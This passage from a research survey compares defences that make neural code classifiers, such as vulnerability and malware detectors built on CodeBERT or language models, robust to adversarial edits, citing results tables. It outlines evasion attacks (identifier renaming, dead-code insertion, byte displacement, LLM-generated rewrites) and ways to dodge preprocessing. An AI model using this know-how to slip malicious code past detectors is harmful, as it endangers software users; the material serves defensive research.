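The next time `sum_header` comes up, the search starts again, because the updated model may have a different weakness. Random augmentation could have picked the swap, and the model would have learned little from it because it already handled the swap well.

### Why the search is expensive

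For an image classifier, one gradient calculation can produce a useful adversarial example, because nudging every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss gives another valid image. But a name or a machine instruction can't be changed slightly, and most changes to a program's bytes would break it. Adversarial training on code therefore requires a search that constructs and tests valid edits throughout training.

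Lucas and colleagues calculated how long adversarial training would take for a malware detector. One published attack took an average of 4,424 seconds per file. A single pass through their training data needed 55,000 batches with four adversarial examples each, and generating them with that attack would have taken about 31 years on one processor.

Researchers have found several ways to approximate the search:

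- **Follow the gradient.** The search generates valid edits but keeps only those that move the program's embedding, the list of numbers the network computes from it, in a direction that should raise the loss.
- **Stop early.** A few rounds of search may produce an edit that is good enough for training, even if it isn't the worst one.
- **Change the embedding directly.** SPACE, a 2022 method for pretrained code models, makes worst-case changes to the embeddings of identifiers. This avoids searching through actual names, but the altered numbers may not correspond to any name.
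- **Imitate other styles.** RoPGen, a 2022 method for authorship attribution, rewrites training programs in different coding styles and also perturbs the gradients during training. The rewritten programs resemble plausible disguises, though they are not necessarily the worst ones for the model.

### Letting the model abstain and read less

In *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (2020), Bielik and Vechev found that adversarial training alone did little to improve robustness. Their models predicted the types of expressions in JavaScript and TypeScript, such as "number" or "string". Bielik and Vechev counted a prediction as robust if no edit in their search produced a wrong answer. Some edits, such as replacing one number with another, changed a program's behaviour but not its types.

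Across five network designs, adversarial training raised robustness by between 0.2 and 7 percentage points and lowered accuracy by about one point. Bielik and Vechev attribute the limited gains to the models' use of the whole program for each prediction. If a prediction can depend on hundreds of lines, an edit to any of them might change it, and there are too many possible edits to train on them all.

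One approach adds two components to adversarial training. The first lets a model abstain when its confidence is low, so it doesn't have to learn an answer for every difficult case. The second limits the model's input by representing the program as a graph and removing as many connections as it can without making the predictions much worse. To predict the type returned by a call to `parseInt`, for example, the model may need only the function's name and the number of arguments. Renaming a variable passed to the function then can't affect the prediction, because that name isn't in the model's input.

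The full method trains several models in sequence. Each one classifies only the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to the next, and a final model classifies whatever remains. For the best network, robustness was 52.1% with ordinary training, 57.9% with adversarial training and 67.0% with the full method. Accuracy was 86.7%, 86.1% and 87.7% respectively. Another network became more robust but lost 2.7 points of accuracy compared with ordinary training.

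When the researchers let the models abstain permanently, one network declined to answer about 70% of the cases and was almost perfectly accurate and robust, but abstaining counted as robust. Some edit could make this network abstain in 10% of the cases it had answered correctly, compared with 24% for a second network. An automated security check could safely use such a model only if an abstention blocked the code or sent it to a reviewer.

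The researchers measured robustness by attacking the trained models with up to 1,300 rounds of search on each program. The main drawback is that the models are trained one after another, so ten models take ten times as long to train as one. It is unclear how well the method would work for vulnerability detection, because a type often depends on a few nearby tokens, while a missing length check may involve several parts of a function and its callers.

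### Two classifiers that have to agree

ZigZag applies a related idea to vulnerability detectors. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust*, argue that adversarial examples often lie close to a classifier's decision boundary, where a small change can flip the label. ZigZag therefore trains two classifiers that share a feature generator, the part of the network that turns code into numbers. Training alternates between two steps:

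1. With the feature generator fixed, the classifiers learn to label the original programs correctly but to disagree as much as possible on edited programs that at least one of them gets wrong.
2. With the classifiers fixed, the feature generator learns to represent edited programs so that the two classifiers agree.

The first step exposes features that allow different answers, and the second removes them. The second step doesn't use the correct labels, so the classifiers could in principle agree on a wrong answer. Training on the original programs is meant to prevent this.

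The researchers used Tigress, a tool that transforms C programs, to apply eight kinds of edit to 6,803 programs. They trained on three kinds and tested on all eight. For a detector that reads small groups of related statements, the results on the original and edited test programs together were:

| Training | F1 score | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Original programs only | 35.7% | 2.5 hours |
| Original and edited programs | 69.8% | 4.7 hours |
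| ZigZag | 81.7% | 11.5 hours |

Adding edited programs produced most of the improvement, and ZigZag contributed another 12 points. On unedited code, ZigZag raised F1 for two of the four detectors tested and lowered it for the other two by 1.4 and 2.7 points.

ZigZag's F1 score was only three points lower on the five kinds of edit left out of training than on the three used in it. Risse and Böhme found much poorer transfer for augmentation, but ZigZag's five new kinds may have resembled the training edits, because all eight came from the same tool, which makes other changes along the way. In one example, an edit that splits a function also turned a `for` loop into a `while` loop and replaced arrays with pointers. A detector could have learned to handle the tool's general style.

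The average scores also understate what an attacker could do by trying several edits. The researchers collected 19 real vulnerabilities that at least one edit could hide from the original detector. At least one edit could still hide 12 of them from the ZigZag version. These edits came from a fixed set, with no search for new weaknesses in the defended model.

### Training malware detectors on real attacks

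Lucas and colleagues tested their defence against a much stronger adversary. They attacked MalConv, the detector that reads raw bytes, in three ways:

- **In-place edits** replace or reorder instructions without making the file longer.
- **Displacement** moves instructions elsewhere in the file and fills the gap with semantic no-ops chosen to mislead the detector.
- **Appended bytes** add misleading data at the end of the file, where it never runs.

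To make training practical, they limited the search to between one and ten rounds per file, fixed slow parts of the attack code, and spread the work over more than 140 processes on 13 servers. One pass through the training data then took between one and ten days.

After training, they attacked each new model again with full access to its parameters and up to 200 rounds of search. They used 100 malicious files that the original detector had identified with high confidence. An attack succeeded if it pushed a file's score below the alarm threshold, which they set separately for each model so that only 0.1% of harmless files would trigger an alarm.

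Random edits provided little protection. Training on random displacement reduced the success rate of displacement attacks from 90% to 78%, and random in-place edits had no effect on in-place attacks. Training on edits chosen with the gradient worked far better, even with very short searches:

| Displacement examples used in training | Average time per example | Success rate of full displacement attacks |
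|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90% |
| Gradient-guided, 1 round | 28 seconds | 30% |
| Gradient-guided, 3 rounds | 45 seconds | 16% |
| Gradient-guided, 5 rounds | 63 seconds | 13% |
| Gradient-guided, 10 rounds | 101 seconds | 9% |

Guided displacement took at most 20% longer to generate than random displacement, so choosing edits at random saved little time. Both methods made the same type of edit, but only the guided edits reliably exposed the model's weaknesses, which may explain why augmentation often disappoints.

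The paper's best result is a drop in attack success from 90% to 5%, but these two figures may not be comparable. The 90% is an average over attacks that could enlarge a file by up to 1%, 3% or 5%. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists success rates of 5%, 8% and 11% at these limits for the best model trained on displacement. These average 8%, so a drop from 90% to about 8% is probably a fairer summary.

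More aggressive adversarial training can make a detector worse. A model trained on files with up to 5% appended bytes detected only 17% of unedited malware at the 0.1% false-alarm rate, down from 96%. Attacks on it succeeded 94% of the time, more often than before adversarial training. If a model barely separates malware from harmless files, a false-alarm rate that low requires a threshold that most malware doesn't reach. A model trained with only 1% appended bytes still detected 90% of unedited malware, and the success rate of appended-byte attacks fell from 84% to 30%.

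Training on one attack only sometimes protected against others. Training on displacement also helped against appended bytes, perhaps because both attacks insert blocks of misleading bytes. Training on in-place edits helped little against either. A model trained on all three attacks was also tested on changes absent from its training, such as renaming sections of the file and adding new ones. It classified 49% of these files correctly, compared with 23% for the original model.

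### Training on files that don't run

Most of the computing time goes into keeping the edited files runnable. But a detector like MalConv never runs a file, so its training examples don't have to work. Lucas and colleagues used this in their 2024 method, GreedyBlock:

1. It estimates which bytes most influence the model's answer.
2. It selects between one and five blocks of influential bytes.
3. It uses the gradient to replace them with misleading values, without checking whether the program still works.
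4. It trains the model to give the file its original label anyway.

During training, the method alters only one file in each batch, which helps preserve accuracy on ordinary files. It also hides random parts of the input and the network (dropout), so that the model can't depend on just a few bytes.

The next table compares the most robust model from each type of training, judged by the attack that worked best against it. The rates for displacement and appended bytes are averages over the three file-size limits.

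| Training | In-place edits succeed | Displacement succeeds | Appended bytes succeed | Unedited malware detected | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26% | 90% | 83% | 96% | Not reported |
| In-place edits | 7% | 74% | 86% | 96% | 341 days |
| Displacement | 13% | 8% | 54% | 93% | 117 days |
| Appended bytes | 19% | 65% | 35% | 87% | 6 days |
| All three attacks | 13% | 14% | 21% | 91% | 173 days |
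| GreedyBlock | 10% | 10% | 13% | 96% | 11 days |

GreedyBlock gave the best overall protection and did not measurably reduce detection of unedited malware. The model resisted all three attacks even though its training examples contained no working attacks. However, the researchers designed the method with these attacks in mind, grouping the altered bytes into blocks to imitate displacement and appended bytes. The attacks had full access to the finished model, but the table includes no other kind of attack.

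The success rates are probably somewhat optimistic as well. The researchers trained 375 models with different settings, attacked each using the same 100 files, and reported the best model. Some of that model's advantage may be luck on those files.

The computing times also need care, because they add up the work of many processes for the earlier methods but measure elapsed time on one server for GreedyBlock. The earlier models trained in one to ten days because many processes ran in parallel. GreedyBlock therefore uses much less hardware but does not necessarily reduce training time by much. Its best model took 11 days, despite the "hours" in the paper's title.

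Testing each model also takes between 1 and 35 days of processor time. To save time, the researchers predicted robustness from quicker measurements, such as the success rate of appended-byte attacks, which take only about five seconds per file. When trained on 81 models, their predictor gave estimates for the other 294 that had a correlation of 0.92 with the measured values. In another experiment, after they had discarded the weaker models, the correlation among the 12 finalists was only 0.06. The predictions can help to eliminate poor models, but choosing between good ones still requires real attacks.

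### Does training on one attack protect against others?

The most direct evidence for source code comes from *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, September 2026), which introduced an attack called Strike. Strike uses a language model to generate dead code, equivalent loops and conditions, and reordered statements for each part of a program. It keeps the most effective changes and then renames identifiers. Strike fooled three small vulnerability detectors in 98.5% of attempts on average.

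The researchers split the test data in half. They ran several attacks on the first half and fine-tuned a separate copy of each detector on the examples from each attack. They then tested these copies on successful adversarial examples from the second half. Accuracy on Strike's examples was:

| Fine-tuned on examples from | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | CodeT5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 64.9% | 72.1% | 68.8% | 68.6% |
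| CODA | 58.1% | 62.2% | 45.8% | 55.4% |
| ALERT | 47.4% | 58.5% | 46.6% | 50.8% |

Duan and colleagues report that training vulnerability detectors on Strike worked best against Strike and also protected them better against CODA and ALERT than training on those attacks did. Strike combines several structural edits with renaming, while ALERT only renames, so the wider range of edits in training may have helped.

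The clone-detection results also suggest that training on one attack helps most against similar attacks. BeamAttack and ITGen only rename identifiers. One detector trained on BeamAttack's examples scored 97.1% on ITGen's, but the three detectors trained on BeamAttack's examples averaged 75.1% on Strike's. Two detectors trained on Strike's own examples scored 89.8% and 92.2% on that attack.

The retrained vulnerability detectors classified 68.6% of the edited programs correctly and got nearly a third wrong. This score is not directly comparable with the roughly 64% accuracy that the vulnerability detectors achieved on unedited code, because the attacks targeted only programs that the original detectors had classified correctly.

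The researchers also tested the fine-tuned detectors on the same examples that had fooled the original detectors, so almost any change to a detector could have corrected some of them. The experiment had no comparison group of detectors fine-tuned for the same time on unedited programs, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the adversarial examples. The researchers didn't rerun the attacks on the retrained detectors either. Lucas and colleagues did this for malware, and the attack success rates they measured are much better evidence of what an attacker could achieve.

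Duan and colleagues found no noticeable loss of accuracy on unedited code. Fine-tuning took only two passes through the data for clone detection and five for vulnerability detection, but creating the examples took more work. For each program in the vulnerability test, Strike used an average of 3.7 language-model requests and about 700 to 1,500 runs of the target detector. The method created the examples once, before fine-tuning, so it carries out only the first round of the min-max procedure.

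### Pulling equivalent programs together

Adversarial training changes a model's representation of a program only indirectly, by penalising wrong labels. Contrastive training changes the representation directly, by teaching the model to place a program close to an equivalent copy and further from other programs.

A common version uses a loss called InfoNCE. Write *s*⁺ for the similarity between a program's representation and that of its equivalent copy, and *s*ⱼ for its similarity to each candidate *j*, including the copy. The loss is

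−ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ],

where τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the loss depends on differences in similarity.

Suppose `sum_header` has a similarity of 0.8 to its renamed copy, 0.6 to a function that sorts a list, and 0.1 to one that opens a file. With τ at 0.5, the loss is 0.65. If training changes the three similarities to 0.9, 0.2 and 0, the loss falls to 0.34. This training needs no "vulnerable" or "benign" labels, so it can use large collections of unlabelled code. It also takes much less computation than adversarial training because it doesn't search for the worst edit. However, it may never show the model the edits that an attacker would find.

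ContraBERT applies this approach to two existing models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. Its edits include renaming variables and functions, reordering statements and inserting dead code. In their 2025 authorship study, Dipongkor and colleagues fine-tuned both ContraBERT models and the two originals to identify who wrote a piece of code. Attacks using the same kinds of edits as ContraBERT's pretraining succeeded substantially less often against the ContraBERT models than against the originals.

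All four models have about 125 million parameters, so size can't explain the difference. But ContraBERT also had extra training on edited code, so some of its advantage might come from seeing those edits, as in ordinary augmentation, rather than from the contrastive loss.

Accuracy on unedited programs changed little:

| Dataset | CodeBERT | ContraBERT version | GraphCodeBERT | ContraBERT version |
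|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode | 60% | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Code Jam, C++ | 98% | 94% | 99% | 98% |
| Code Jam, Java | 98% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Code Jam, Python | 92% | 91% | 94% | 92% |
| GitHub, C | 94% | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| GitHub, Java | 98% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

The largest loss was four points, or about six programs, on a dataset of only 160. ContraBERT needs additional pretraining, but its models are the same size as the originals, so they take about as much compute to run.

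Dipongkor and colleagues argue that contrastive pretraining forces a model to rely on structure instead of names. If so, it should also help against edits that were not used in pretraining, but their finding concerns edits that match those used in pretraining. Deleting comments and adding print statements were among the most successful attacks in the study, and neither was among ContraBERT's training edits. The token analysis doesn't settle whether the explanation is right either, since the two original models also relied on many kinds of token. The attacks used a fixed list of edits, so the study doesn't show how ContraBERT would fare against an attacker who searched for its weaknesses.

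Like augmentation, the min-max objective doesn't train a model to change its answer when a patch fixes a flaw. Contrastive training can, if the functions it separates from the original include patched versions. A sorting function is easy to tell apart from `sum_header`, but the patched version of `sum_header` differs from it by only one line. PatchCon uses pairs of vulnerable and patched functions for this purpose.

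## Can redundant code and names be removed before classification?

Adversarial and contrastive training try to teach a model to ignore irrelevant edits. Normalisation undoes the edits instead, by rewriting each program into a standard form before the model sees it. Write *c* for the rewriting tool, the normaliser. If *c* turns a program *x* and its edited version *t(x)* into exactly the same text, then

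f(c(t(x))) = f(c(x))

for any classifier *f*. The model receives the same input both times, so its answer can't depend on which version someone submitted. No search, however long, can find an exception among the edits that *c* cancels out.

Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020) call this approach "normalize-and-predict" in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*. They also train the model on normalised programs, since otherwise its training data would not include the standard form.

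### A standard form for `sum_header`

A normaliser for the running example could work in three steps:

1. **Remove dead code.** Nothing reads `spare`, so its declaration goes.
2. **Fix the order.** Where neighbouring declarations can safely trade places, put character arrays before integers.
3. **Standardise the names.** Number the remaining names in order of appearance.

All four versions of the function then become:

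```c
int F1(const char *P1, size_t P2) {
    char V1[16] = {0};
    int V2 = 0;
    memcpy(V1, P1, P2);
    for (int V3 = 0; V3 < 16; V3++)
        V2 += V1[V3];
    return V2;
}
```

The tool has to sort the declarations before it numbers the names. Otherwise, `buf` would be `V1` in the original and `V2` in the version with swapped declarations. The sorting rule can't use the programmer's names, so if the function had two integers that both start at 0, the tool would have to tell them apart by how later code uses them.

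Converting the code to standard form keeps the name `memcpy` because it identifies a library function. It also keeps the patch that rejects any `n` above 16, so the patched and unpatched functions have different standard forms. The fix remains in the model's input, but the model is not guaranteed to recognise it.

Maisch, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Same Same But Different*, built a normaliser of this kind, Nocte, to catch plagiarism in student Java programs. Nocte turns each program into a code property graph, which combines its syntax tree with its order of execution and its dependencies. It applies each of 14 rewriting rules until the rule no longer finds a match, deletes statements that can't affect the program's state, and sorts the rest. JPlag, a conventional tool that looks for matching runs of tokens, then compares the results. In tests with 1,037 original and 540 obfuscated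 programs, Nocte significantly improved detection of plagiarism disguised by inserted code or refactoring, but plagiarism disguised by an AI model remained a problem.

### When the standard forms differ

Suppose someone adds a branch to `sum_header` that runs only if `debug_level` is above 9, and code in another file never sets it above 3. The branch is dead, but a tool that analyses only this function can't detect this. If the tool keeps the branch, the edited function has a different standard form from the original and the guarantee no longer applies. If the tool deletes every branch that looks unlikely to run, it will sometimes delete live code, which could include a flaw or the check that prevents one.

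Reading the whole program would solve this case but not every case. Yefet and colleagues point out that detecting unreachable code is undecidable in general, as is checking whether two programs are equivalent.

A normaliser also can't undo edits that its rules don't cover. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) tested a method on refactored code, although it was designed for inserted and reordered statements, and found no measurable protection. In three of the four datasets, plagiarised pairs looked slightly less alike with the method than without it. Maisch and colleagues acknowledge that Nocte has the same limitation. The small gains from the agent that rewrote naturally edited code suggest that ordinary refactoring is hard to reverse in any case.

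### What a standard form throws away

Wang and colleagues work out how much accuracy this kind of robustness can cost. Put two programs in the same group if a chain of the allowed edits connects them. A classifier is robust to those edits exactly when it gives a single answer for each group. Its best possible accuracy is therefore

Σ over groups G of [ max over labels y of P(x is in G and has label y) ].

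Suppose two programmers write identical code except that one uses `for` loops and the other uses `while` loops, and the first wrote 60 of 100 programs. A classifier given the original code can attribute all 100 correctly. If a normaliser first turns every `for` loop into a `while` loop, the best the classifier can do is name the first programmer every time and get 60 right. This kind of robustness doesn't lower the best possible accuracy if all the programs that the normaliser makes identical have the same label.

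Wang and colleagues tested their method on two authorship models, using an attack that searches for the most misleading combination of edits. They report accuracy on attacked programs as much as 70% higher than with no defence and 45% higher than with adversarial training. Training took less than 12 hours, compared with more than 20 days for adversarial training. However, they designed the normaliser around the same edits that the attack used, so these are best-case results.

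Standardising code can expose faulty labels in vulnerability datasets. In *SCoPE*, Gonçalves, Dias and colleagues (2024) standardised names and removed comments in a dataset of C and C++ functions and found 905 duplicates. One pair had opposite labels, although the functions differed only in name (`pos` and `length`). A developer had probably renamed the function in the same commit that fixed a flaw elsewhere, and the dataset's creators had treated every function changed in that commit as vulnerable.

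Normalising the code barely changed the F1 scores of three small detectors. But the detectors scored only 49% to 53% on balanced data, about the same as guessing, so normalisation could not have made them much less accurate.

### Hiding every name, or only the strange ones

Yefet and colleagues compared several defences against their attack, DAMP, on code2vec, a model that predicts Java method names. The simplest defence replaces every variable name with an "unknown" symbol. A less drastic one, outlier detection, represents each name and literal value as a list of numbers, finds the variable furthest from the average of the others, and hides that variable's name if the distance exceeds a threshold.

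| Defence | Needs retraining | F1 on unedited code | Renaming attack succeeds | Unused-variable attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 100 | 94.0% | 77.2% |
| Hide all names after training | No | 80.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Hide all names during training too | Yes | 90.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Outlier detection | No | 97.9 | 25.7% | 3.3% |
| Adversarial training | Yes | 95.0 | 31.2% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Yes | 85.1 | 86.4% | 68.9% |
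| Limit vocabulary to 10,000 names | Yes | 92.7 | 93.4% | 68.9% |

Training without names halved the drop in performance caused by hiding them, because the model learned to use other information in the code. Adversarial fine-tuning makes a single pass over edited examples after ordinary training. It produced less accurate and less robust models than using edited examples throughout training.

The F1 scores cover only methods that the original model named correctly, so that model scores 100 by construction. The scores don't count any of the original model's mistakes that a retrained model corrects, so they may overstate how much accuracy retraining loses.

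The 0% success rates for unused variables may not apply to other inserted code, which could still change the model's answer. The unused-variable attack relies on giving the new variable a misleading name, which hiding names removes.

Outlier detection looks like the best compromise, but Yefet and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't have access to the filter. An attacker with access could search for names that mislead the model without standing out. Names chosen to fit the context, like those from ALERT, would presumably also be harder to filter.

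Predicting a method's name depends heavily on variable names, so hiding them may reduce accuracy less in other tasks. Gonçalves (2025), in *Robustness of AI Models in Software Vulnerability Detection*, tested this on a vulnerability detector built from Llama 3.2, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. Fixed edits to the code lowered the detector's F1 score from 66% to 59%, and fine-tuning on edited code raised it to 65%. Also replacing all variable and function names made renaming attacks useless but lowered the score to 63%. The test set had only about 1,000 functions, so the two-point drop is uncertain.

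### Keeping only what affects one operation

Program slicing discards much more of the program. The tool chooses an operation, the slicing criterion, and works backwards from it. It keeps only the statements that can affect the values the operation uses or whether it runs. For the `memcpy` call in the patched `sum_header`, the slice is:

```c
int sum_header(const char *src, size_t n) {
    char buf[16] = {0};
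    if (n > 16) return -1;
    memcpy(buf, src, n);
}
```

The length check stays because it decides whether the copy runs. Slicing removes the sum and the loop, and it would also remove `spare` and any added print statement or other code that has no effect on the copy. It can therefore discard inserted code without determining whether it is dead code. Slicing doesn't change names, so renaming still affects the result.

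A branch that appears to change `n` before the copy has to stay in the slice unless the tool can prove it never runs. The tool also has to choose the right operation to slice around. In a function that copies a buffer and then opens an unrelated file, a slice around the file opening would leave out the copy and its overflow.

### Slices chosen by a language model

*LLMxCPG* uses a fine-tuned language model to choose which code to keep. The model writes queries for Joern, a tool that searches code property graphs, to find paths along which data could reach a dangerous operation. A slicer then adds all the code that affects those paths, and a second fine-tuned model labels the resulting slice. The slices were 68% to 91% shorter than the original code.

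The researchers tested four edits on three datasets. FormAI contains programs written by language models, while PrimeVul and SVEN contain code from real projects. Each cell gives accuracy, then recall:

| Edit | FormAI | PrimeVul | SVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or comments deleted | 81.5%, 80.5% | 72.5%, 45.0% | 60.2%, 95.3% |
| Parameters renamed | 81.5%, 80.5% | 73.8%, 47.5% | 55.5%, 69.8% |
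| Unexecuted code inserted | 80.7%, 80.0% | 66.5%, 32.5% | 62.2%, 62.8% |
| Code moved to a separate function | 83.6%, 80.0% | 67.5%, 67.5% | 62.2%, 86.8% |

Deleting comments had no effect because the slices contain none. The system was stable on FormAI but much less stable on real code. On SVEN, inserting unexecuted code cut recall from 95.3% to 62.8%, meaning the detector missed many more flaws. Accuracy still rose by two points because the detector also raised fewer false alarms.

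However, the researchers applied the edits to the slices instead of the original programs, so the inserted code never went through the slicer that was supposed to remove it. The table therefore measures only the second model's robustness. The complete system might do better, because the slicer could remove the inserted code, or worse, if an edit led the first model to write a poor query.

Without slicing, accuracy fell to 67.6% on FormAI, 48.8% on PrimeVul and 50.8% on SVEN. These drops overstate the benefit of slicing because the second model had been trained on slices rather than whole functions.

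Poor queries were a major source of error. Three security experts examined the queries behind 25 wrong answers. In 40% of these cases the query looked for the wrong type of flaw, and in another 32% it missed context needed to recognise the right one.

### Finding malicious code in large packages

Slicing is particularly attractive for detecting malware in npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, because a few harmful lines may sit among thousands of harmless ones. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection*, used taint-based slicing, which follows data from a sensitive source to a risky operation. For example, a slice might contain the code that reads a password from the program's environment and sends it over the network.

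A 6.7-billion-parameter language model, DeepSeek-Coder, scored each slice from 0 to 1. The researchers classed a package as malicious if any of its slices scored at least 0.8. Slicing reduced the average input from 162,920 tokens to 403:

| Input | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole package, split every 500 tokens | 75.41% | 87.05% | 55.52% |
| Slices based on control flow | 75.65% | 95.98% | 60.49% |
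| Taint-based slices | 87.04% | 96.23% | 72.90% |

Not all the reported accuracy figures match the reported precision and recall. Given the numbers of malicious and benign packages, the precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 83% for taint-based slices and 70% for token splitting, so slicing still has a clear advantage.

A bigger problem is that these results cover only 2,537 of the 7,309 packages in the dataset. Even after the researchers removed unusable packages and those without sensitive operations, 44% of the remaining malicious packages produced no slices. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this largely to obfuscation and to code generated at run time. The test therefore leaves out many of the packages that would best show whether slicing can cope with obfuscation. A scanner that passed every package without slices would catch only about 41% of the 2,600 malicious packages that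 remained after filtering.

### Decoding before slicing

Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues (2026), in *CASHEWS*, try to make such packages readable first. The work was funded by Socket, a company that scans packages for malware. Their preprocessor, also called CASHEWS, has four steps:

1. It decodes hidden text and simplifies expressions, repeating this because one layer of obfuscation may conceal another.
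2. It separates bundled modules and code stored inside strings.
3. It slices backwards from sensitive operations.
4. It shortens very long names and values.

One file hid its function names in a shuffled table. DeepSeek V4 Flash labelled the original file "likely a legitimate commercial library". After the table was decoded, the model identified code that sent system information and licence credentials to an outside address.

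The main test used 512 files of more than 25,000 tokens, 166 of them malicious. If a processed file was still too large, the scanner could fall back on the three parts with the most sensitive operations. The results for a scanner that uses a single prompt were:

| Model | Malware missed, original | Malware missed, processed | Malware missed, with fallback | Model cost, original | Model cost, with fallback |
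|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 36.7% | 27.7% | 21.1% | $1.63 | $2.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.9% | 26.5% | 19.3% | $6.26 | $12.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34.3% | 24.1% | 15.7% | $4.67 | $9.34 |

Across this scanner and a second, multi-stage one, the share of files the models could analyse rose from 69.1–85.7% to at least 98.8%. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues count a file as "benign" whenever a scanner can't read it, so much of the improvement comes from fitting files into the model's input and isn't evidence that the models became less sensitive to edits.

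The paper also reports a net cost saving of 34.6%, but not for the setup with the highest coverage. The fallback raised the total cost for every model and scanner, partly because they now analysed files they had previously skipped.

CASHEWS sliced only 27.3% of the large files. It keeps the unsliced code when a file is too complex, when it finds no sensitive operation, or when the program might build and run new code. These precautions reduce the risk of deleting malicious code, but they leave many insertions in place.

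Preprocessing can also remove useful evidence. On the full set of 4,884 files, most of them small, the multi-stage scanner with GPT-5.6 Luna missed 13.2% of malware with preprocessing and 9.5% without it. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues therefore recommend CASHEWS mainly for large files.

### Errors and attacks in the preprocessor

A normaliser has to parse code before it can rewrite it, and simple parsers often fail on real code. Macros prevented the original SCoPE tool from processing 3,614 of 15,649 functions. A later version handles macros, and *Enhancing Large Language Models with Faster Code Preprocessing for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that it raised a detector's F1 score from 66% to 67%. A deployed system still needs a rule for code it can't process. Passing it through unchanged loses the guarantee, while rejecting it could block legitimate programs.

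An attacker can try to trigger these failures on purpose. CASHEWS limits the time, memory and output of each step so that a hostile file can't use up the machine's resources. But when a file exceeds a limit, CASHEWS may skip that step, so an attacker can make a file complex enough to avoid slicing. Some obfuscated values can be recovered only by running part of the file, so CASHEWS also has to isolate that code from the rest of the system.

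An attacker who knows the preprocessing rules may be able to make the preprocessor delete the malicious code and keep something harmless. Even a robust classifier would then receive no evidence of the attack. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues acknowledge that both slicing and shortening could fail in this way, but they don't measure how often. The malware in their study came from packages published between January 2025 and July 2026, before the paper appeared, so the attackers had little reason to design it against CASHEWS.

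## Can a detector's robustness be proved instead of tested?

Most of the robustness figures so far depend on a list of edits or a search, and a better search might find what the first one missed. This has happened often with image classifiers. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) note in *RS-Del* that attackers defeated six of the nine defences accepted for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 months before it took place.

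A certified defence proves robustness instead of searching for attacks that succeed. For each program, it calculates a certified radius, the number of edits of a stated kind within which the model's answer can't change. The proof covers every attack within that radius, including those nobody has invented yet.

### Voting over altered copies

The main technique is randomised smoothing. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of an input, has the model classify each one, and takes the majority vote. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, developed a version for images that researchers later adapted to code. Each copy shows only *k* randomly chosen pixels out of *d* and hides the rest. If an attacker has changed *r* pixels, the probability that a copy shows at least one of them is

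Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k),

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *d*. In all the other copies the changed pixels are hidden, so the original and the attacked image look identical and get the same vote. The attack can therefore change at most a share Δ of the votes. If the winning label has more than 0.5 + Δ, no choice of *r* pixels can overturn it.

On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, showing 45 pixels per copy gave about 97% accuracy and a median certified radius of 8 pixels.

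The defender can't classify every possible copy, so they classify a sample and calculate a lower bound on the true vote share. The guarantee then holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. The defender sees only the submitted version of a program, which may already contain edits. In that case, the certificate means that the original would have received the same answer, provided it lies within the radius.

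### Voting on renamed code

*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, March 2026) applied this idea to renaming. Its defence, ENBECOME, needs no training and no access to the model's parameters. It makes 100 copies of each function and alters 90% of the identifiers in each copy by inserting, replacing or deleting random characters. The model then classifies every copy, and ENBECOME returns the majority label.

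Write *h* for the number of identifiers, *k* for the number that each copy keeps unaltered, and *r* for the number that the attacker has renamed. A copy keeps at least one of the attacker's names with probability

β = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k).

ENBECOME certifies the answer if

lower bound − β × upper bound > 0.5,

where the two bounds enclose the true share of votes for that answer.

The version of `sum_header` with the unused variable `spare` has seven names, including the function's own. Suppose all 100 copies get the answer "vulnerable". The lower bound is then about 0.933, because a true share of 0.933 would produce 100 unanimous votes only once in a thousand samples (0.933¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001). The upper bound is almost exactly 1. The left side of the test is then:

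| Names the attacker changes | One name kept per copy | Two names kept per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.790 | 0.648 |
| 2 | 0.648 | 0.409 |
| 3 | 0.505 | 0.219 |
| 4 | 0.362 | 0.076 |

The certified radius is 3 if each copy keeps one name but only 1 if it keeps two. ENBECOME's 90% setting roughly corresponds to keeping one name out of seven.

Keeping no names, as in the normalisation described earlier, would make β zero and the radius unlimited. Keeping one name limits the radius to less than half the names, however many copies the defender makes, because an attacker who controls half the names could control half the votes.

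### Results against existing attacks

Han and colleagues compared ENBECOME with RoPGen and SPACE, two defences that retrain the model. All three protected CodeBERT on a task that asks whether a function contains a defect:

| Defence | MHM succeeds | ALERT succeeds | CODA succeeds | Average | Accuracy on unedited code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.12% | 46.80% | 44.39% | 42.43% | 61.86% |
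| SPACE | 23.40% | 29.85% | 28.64% | 27.29% | 64.23% |
| RoPGen | 20.50% | 21.47% | 23.34% | 21.77% | 63.40% |
| ENBECOME | 8.80% | 8.74% | 11.70% | 9.74% | 62.15% |

The average certified radius was 1.63 renamings, in functions with an average of 6.55 identifiers. In clone detection it was 2.39 out of 8.20.

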